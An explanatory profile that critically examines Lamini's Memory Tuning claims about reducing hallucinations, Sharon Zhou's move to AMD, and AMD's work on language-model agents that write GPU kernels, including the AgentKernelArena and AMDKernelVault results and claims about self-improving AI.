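The experiment is good evidence that a model can memorize arbitrary text without obvious harm, but weaker evidence about why models hallucinate in everyday use. The paper presents loss curves and six sample answers but no table of accuracy scores, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, far fewer than the billion facts the team thinks such a system could hold. One sample also points to a gap in the argument, because it shows two models making up facts despite their perfect recall of others. Asked whether men and women have the same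 number of ribs, the model trained on random strings cited an invented study, and the model trained on true answers said that men have 14 ribs and women 12.

### Eighteen right answers out of 19

Lamini's main evidence that the method worked in practice was that a Fortune 500 customer had reached 95% accuracy in turning employees' questions into SQL, compared with 50% using other approaches. The company described this as cutting hallucinations from 50% to 5%. Zhou's course on accuracy also involved turning questions into SQL.

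Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents* describes a customer that wrote 19 test questions about a single database table. The customer's existing system answered five correctly, or 26%. In one typical failure, a request for April's costs produced a valid query with the month in the wrong format, which returned nothing and raised no error. Lamini had language models generate about 1,000 pairs of questions and queries, trained Mistral 2 7B on them for 30 minutes, looked at what still failed and repeated the process. The final score of 94.7% corresponds to 18 correct answers out of 19.

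With only 19 questions, the margin of error runs from about 74% to nearly 100%. Even that range is too favorable, because Lamini used examples from those questions to guide the generation of training data and checked each new version against them. The 50% was the best the customer's own teams had achieved with RAG, and Lamini does not say whether they used the same questions. Half of 19 is not a whole number, so the figure is either rounded or from a different test.

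Lamini reported results for other tasks in less detail.

| Task | Comparison | With Memory Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL for the Fortune 500 customer | 26% before tuning; 50% with RAG | 94.7% |
| SQL in a demonstration made with Meta | 30% | 95% |
| Sorting documents into 900 categories | Not given | 100% |
| Matching product codes | 1% with RAG | 88% |

The product codes are the most natural use for the method, because a code is arbitrary and an almost correct one is useless. Lamini was not always careful in summarizing its results. In its website footer, it promised to reduce hallucinations by 95%, although a fall from 50% to 5% is a 90% reduction.

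Outside testing is scarce. *Getting the Facts Right*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses his investment and repeats the SQL result, but attributes it to Llama 3 instead of Mistral. The LessWrong forum post *Lamini's targeted hallucination reduction may be a big deal* considers what would follow "if these claims are true".

### Facts the model never saw

Memory Tuning can only help with facts that someone has chosen and trained into the model. When a price or policy changes, the model has to be trained again, whereas a company using RAG can replace a document. Li and colleagues accept that the method is limited to chosen facts and describe their aim as removing "specific targeted hallucinations". They also argue that the usual test, which uses questions kept out of training, is unfair here because no model could guess the random code of a product it had never seen. They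 recommend tests that cover the same facts without copying the training examples. Lamini said that customers could combine Memory Tuning with RAG.

Cost is the other difficulty. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model of 400 billion weights for 100 passes over its general training data would take 350,000 AMD chips about three months and use $68 million of electricity. (Their figure for the total computation, 3.43 × 10²⁴ operations, must be too low, since those chips could perform that many in about five hours.) Training a few adapters per fact is meant to avoid this expense. It probably saves a lot, but *Getting the Facts Right* points out that the team never reported the cost of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so how much it saves is unknown.

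Later research supports part of Lamini's explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model has no pattern to learn from when a fact is arbitrary and rare. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after general training. Repeating a fact 100 times, as Lamini did, addresses that problem for the chosen facts. But they also blame the way developers grade models, because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know" and a model therefore scores higher by guessing. Memory Tuning doesn't address this second cause, which would explain the invented ribs.

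### Diamos leaves, and the accounts stay private

Diamos left Lamini in 2024, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*, which cites his LinkedIn profile and gives no reason for his departure. He probably left in the second half of the year, since he accepted VentureBeat's award for the company that July. He kept working with AMD's chips, and TensorWave's *ScalarLM* (2025) introduces him as co-founder of ScalarLM, free software for training and running language models on ROCm.

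Little is known about how Lamini did as a business. Speeda Edge's *Lamini*, a company profile, lists AMD, the investment platform AngelList, NordicTrack and several undisclosed government agencies as users in September 2024. Lamini said that its largest customer, which it did not name, was expanding to more than 1,000 GPUs for 10,000 developers on a network cut off from the internet. In 2023 Lamini counted 5,000 companies on its waiting list, but they had only expressed interest.

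Speeda Edge lists Lamini as having 11 to 50 employees and charging 50 cents per million tokens plus $1 per training step. At that rate, the 500 steps that Lamini's documentation suggests for a small SQL project would cost $500, and the 10,000 it suggests for 10,000 facts would cost $10,000. The profile gives no revenue or valuation, so it is unclear whether Lamini was earning enough to continue on its own when Zhou and several colleagues left for AMD in June 2025.

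## AMD: using AI to write the code that runs AI (2025 to 2026)

In June 2025, Zhou announced on X that she and several Lamini employees were joining AMD. An AMD spokesperson told CRN that the move was strictly a hiring, not an acquisition, unlike AMD's recent deal for the team at the chip startup Untether AI. The chipmaker already owned a stake in Lamini and had bought three companies in the month before the announcement.

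Zhou became vice president of AI. She said she would do research and teach, working closely with Vamsi Boppana, the head of AMD's AI group, and the executives Ramine Roane and Anush Elangovan. The notes to Chain of Thought's *AMD's Challenge to NVIDIA* (2025), a podcast recorded at an AMD event that month, describe her plans for attracting outside developers, including a "happy path" that would let newcomers contribute to AMD's software without trouble. SemiAnalysis had found the year before that ordinary users had a great deal of trouble with that software.

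Neither Zhou nor AMD said what the move meant for Lamini, which had now lost both founders. HumanX writes in its biography for the 2026 conference that Zhou "was" Lamini's founder and chief executive, but the line under her name still lists her in that role. It is unclear whether the company closed or carried on in some form without her.

### What a kernel does

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. In December 2025, Zhou and three AMD colleagues presented a tutorial, *How to Build Agents to Generate Kernels for Faster LLMs* (Rafati, Li and colleagues, 2025), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Mexico City. The tutorial explained kernels using a program that adds two lists of about a million numbers. The kernel contains the instructions for adding a single pair. The GPU runs it about a million times, in 4,096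 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread uses its position to determine which pair to add.

The addition itself takes almost no time. For each one, the chip has to read two numbers from memory and write one back, moving 12 bytes for a single operation, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Multiplying large matrices is different because the chip can use each number many times after fetching it. Programmers therefore start by finding out whether memory or arithmetic is limiting a kernel's speed.

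The presenters taught several remedies. If neighboring threads read neighboring memory locations, the GPU can combine their requests into fewer accesses. In a filter that processes a 3-by-3 patch of an image, writing out all nine multiplications avoids the work of managing a loop. A programmer can also merge several operations into one kernel, so the chip does not have to store a temporary result after each. Triton, a Python-like language for writing kernels, makes such merging much easier.

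Training or running a model repeats the same kernels an enormous number of times on hardware that is expensive to buy or rent, so faster kernels save money. How much they save depends on the kernel's share of the running time. If a kernel takes up 20% of the running time and becomes twice as fast, the whole job takes 10% less time. Making it nine times faster would still cut the total time by less than 18%.

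### Write, test, time, try again

Tuning a kernel by hand takes expertise and many attempts. In the tutorial's method, a language model writes a kernel, and other software compiles it, runs it on test inputs, compares the output with that of a trusted version and times it. The model then receives the errors or the timing and writes another version. AMD's system also looks up technical documentation for the model to use and saves the model's attempts as data for later training.

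Zhou presented the part on training. It compares the model to a student during fine-tuning and to a gamer during reinforcement learning, where the model scores points for its kernels. Both methods change the model's weights, so its first attempt at the next kernel should be better. Without training, the loop improves only the kernel.

The correctness check is essential because a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer. One of the tutorial's slides contains an example, apparently by accident. Its code copies the second list of numbers over the first, which would compile but produce wrong sums. The complete program, four slides later, has the correct line and checks every sum.

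### AgentKernelArena, where AMD's own agent came first

In July 2026, AMD released a free test suite for AI agents that do this work. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes its 214 tasks; Zhou is fifth of the eight authors. In 148 of the tasks, the agent has to speed up a Triton kernel. In another 36, it has to speed up a kernel written in HIP, AMD's close counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA language. In 26, the agent turns a PyTorch operation into a HIP kernel, and in the last four it works inside a complete software library.

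A kernel earns 20 points if it compiles, another 100 if its output is correct on every test input, and 100 times its speedup over the original. A correct kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast earns 20 + 100 + 150 = 270 points, and one that is correct but no faster earns 220. The agent only edits the kernel, while a separate program does all the testing and timing in the same way for every agent.

The team tried six combinations of agent and model on 44 of the tasks, using AMD's MI300X chip. Each agent had an hour per task and instructions to produce up to three versions. The table gives the speedups, where 1.00 means no change.

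| Agent (model) | 20 HIP tasks: mean | HIP: median | 20 Triton tasks: mean | Triton: median | 4 library tasks: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEAK v3 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 9.04 | 3.03 | 2.75 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 6.08 | 3.05 | 1.95 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 5.27 | 2.85 | 1.71 | 1.03 | Not given |
| Cursor (Opus 4.6) | 5.03 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Cursor (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 3.06 | 1.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
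| Cursor (Composer 2) | 1.34 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

All six got every HIP kernel right, so they differed there only in speed. GEAK v3, which AMD built for this job, has the highest mean speedup in every category. On the HIP tasks, its median is practically the same as Claude Code's, and its lead in the mean comes from about a tenth of its kernels, which ran roughly 39 times faster or more. On the Triton tasks, it has the highest median too.

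Very large speedups can raise an agent's average score a lot because the scoring puts no cap on points for speed. Younesian and colleagues say they deliberately weighted correctness heavily, but speed contributed 904 of the 1,024 points in GEAK's average HIP score. Two agents that do equally well on a typical kernel can therefore end up hundreds of points apart.

AMD was also testing its own specialist agent, GEAK, against general coding agents. *GEAK V3* describes an agent with task planning, a memory and a database of expert knowledge. In these tests, the agent also ran several sub-agents in parallel and selected among their edits. GEAK and the best Claude Code setup used the same model, so the gap between them comes from the software around the model. All the agents had the same one-hour limit, but several sub-agents can probably try more in an hour than one agent can. Younesian and colleagues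 point out the difference in design and warn against treating results on 44 tasks as a ranking. Their code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.

The library tasks are the best guide to what a company might save, because they come from rocPRIM, which AMD's engineers had already tuned heavily. The best mean speedup on these tasks was 1.20x. Much of the ninefold gain on the HIP tasks was probably possible because the original kernels left a lot of room for improvement.

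### A small model trained on AMD kernels

Most of the kernel code available for training language models was written for Nvidia's chips. AMD has a tool that translates it, but the translation can keep assumptions that only suit Nvidia's chips. For example, Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data center chips run them in groups of 64. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to supply examples written for AMD's chips.

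The paper, from September 2026, has 17 authors. Four are joint lead authors, and Zhou is second to last, just before Emad Barsoum. The NeurIPS tutorial's acknowledgments list Zhou and Barsoum under "Leadership", so she probably did more to direct the work than to write the code.

The collection contains 62,153 HIP kernels, 39,893 Triton kernels and 2,377 questions and answers about AMD's libraries. The team's software ran the kernels on AMD GPUs and kept those whose output matched a PyTorch reference. Many kernels are variants, so the collection covers fewer distinct problems than it has kernels. One part, for example, has 22,397 kernels for 5,910 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote much of the HIP code.

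To show that the data was useful, the team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it first, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for code that compiled, was correct and ran fast. Here they did cap the reward for speed, so that a few extreme timings would not dominate the training.

The main test was to write HIP versions of 200 PyTorch operations, with one attempt at each. Before fine-tuning, the small model got 14.5% right. Fine-tuning raised this to 31.5% and reinforcement learning to 34.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5, which had written much of the training data. The small model could beat GPT-5 because its fine-tuning examples included only kernels that had passed the checks. During reinforcement learning, it also learned from the test results of its own attempts, including the failed ones.

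Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference on a set of 184 Triton kernels, where each model had three attempts. It raised the share of correct kernels from 10.3% to 33.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the larger models, reached 29.8%.

Other models beat the trained model on some measures. In the main test, slightly more of Sonnet 4's HIP kernels compiled (85.0% against 83.5%). At speeding up existing HIP kernels, GPT-5 was correct more often (87% against 84%) and achieved larger speedups. On 31 Triton kernels chosen for AMD's chips, the trained model got 13 right and Sonnet 4 got 11, but Sonnet 4's ran faster. In the larger Triton set, Sonnet 4 solved 18 of the 84 tasks in the second-hardest group and the trained model solved 13. No model solved any in the hardest group.

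All the rival models date from 2025, and Younesian and colleagues had already used newer ones two months earlier, so the result does not show that a small specialized model beats the best general models. Liu and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the training data but did not check it for near-copies written in different code, which could have made the tests easier.

The model succeeds on its first try only 34% of the time, so it still needs a loop of testing and revision. But a company can run all those attempts on its own machines instead of paying for repeated calls to a larger model, and Lamini had sold customers on much the same advantage.

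### What gets better in "self-improving AI"

Zhou has presented this work as an early form of self-improving AI. In February 2026 she discussed it on the podcast Eye on A.I. (2026). According to the episode notes, she explained how language models are starting to write and optimize their own kernels, and how hardware measurements can serve as rewards. The notes describe kernel optimization as possibly "one of the most overlooked scaling levers", and part of the conversation compared kernels that are ten times faster with ten times more computing power. She was bolder on her closing slide at NeurIPS, where she promised "machines teaching themselves to go faster" and servers that write their own kernels.

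The core of the case is sound. Software can grade a kernel without human help by timing it and checking its output against a reference answer, so a model can practice on thousands of kernels. Any speedup the model finds also benefits every later use of that kernel, including training the next model.

But a faster kernel computes the same thing as the old one, apart from small rounding differences, so the model running on it gives essentially the same answers in less computing time. The model becomes more capable only if someone uses the saved time for something else, such as more training or longer reasoning. Kernels ten times faster would be equivalent to ten times the computing power only if nearly all of the work sped up that much. The speedup of 1.20 on rocPRIM suggests that this will be hard wherever engineers have already optimized the code well.

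Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and the Qwen results show that the model became better at writing kernels. But people chose the tasks and designed the rewards, and a larger model supplied many of the examples. The reported tests cover only kernels, so they do not show whether the model improved at anything else. It may have become worse at other tasks, because training on a new task can erase old skills. Eye on A.I. lists this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, among the remaining problems that Zhou discussed.

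Success on kernels also may not carry over to work that is harder to grade. Even within this narrow field, the trained model was right 84% of the time when improving a HIP kernel but 34% of the time when writing one from a PyTorch operation. Much other work has no reference answer to check against and no running time to measure, as Zhou knew from HYPE. On Chain of Thought, she predicted that "vibes based feedback" could help guide models, presumably meaning people's general impressions of an answer. That would extend training to tasks without a measurable result, but it would also bring back the cost and inconsistency of human judges.

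### Her position in 2026

Zhou's job at AMD seems to have grown. *Build AI Systems That Scale at Advancing AI*, AMD's page for its July 2026 conference in San Francisco, lists her as "VP of Engineering & AI" and "AI Chief of Staff", which appears to be her most recent published title as of December 2026. The page features her among five AMD leaders, including the chief executive, Lisa Su. AMD does not describe her duties, but the title adds engineering, and probably some coordination of the company's AI work, to the research and teaching she was hired to do.
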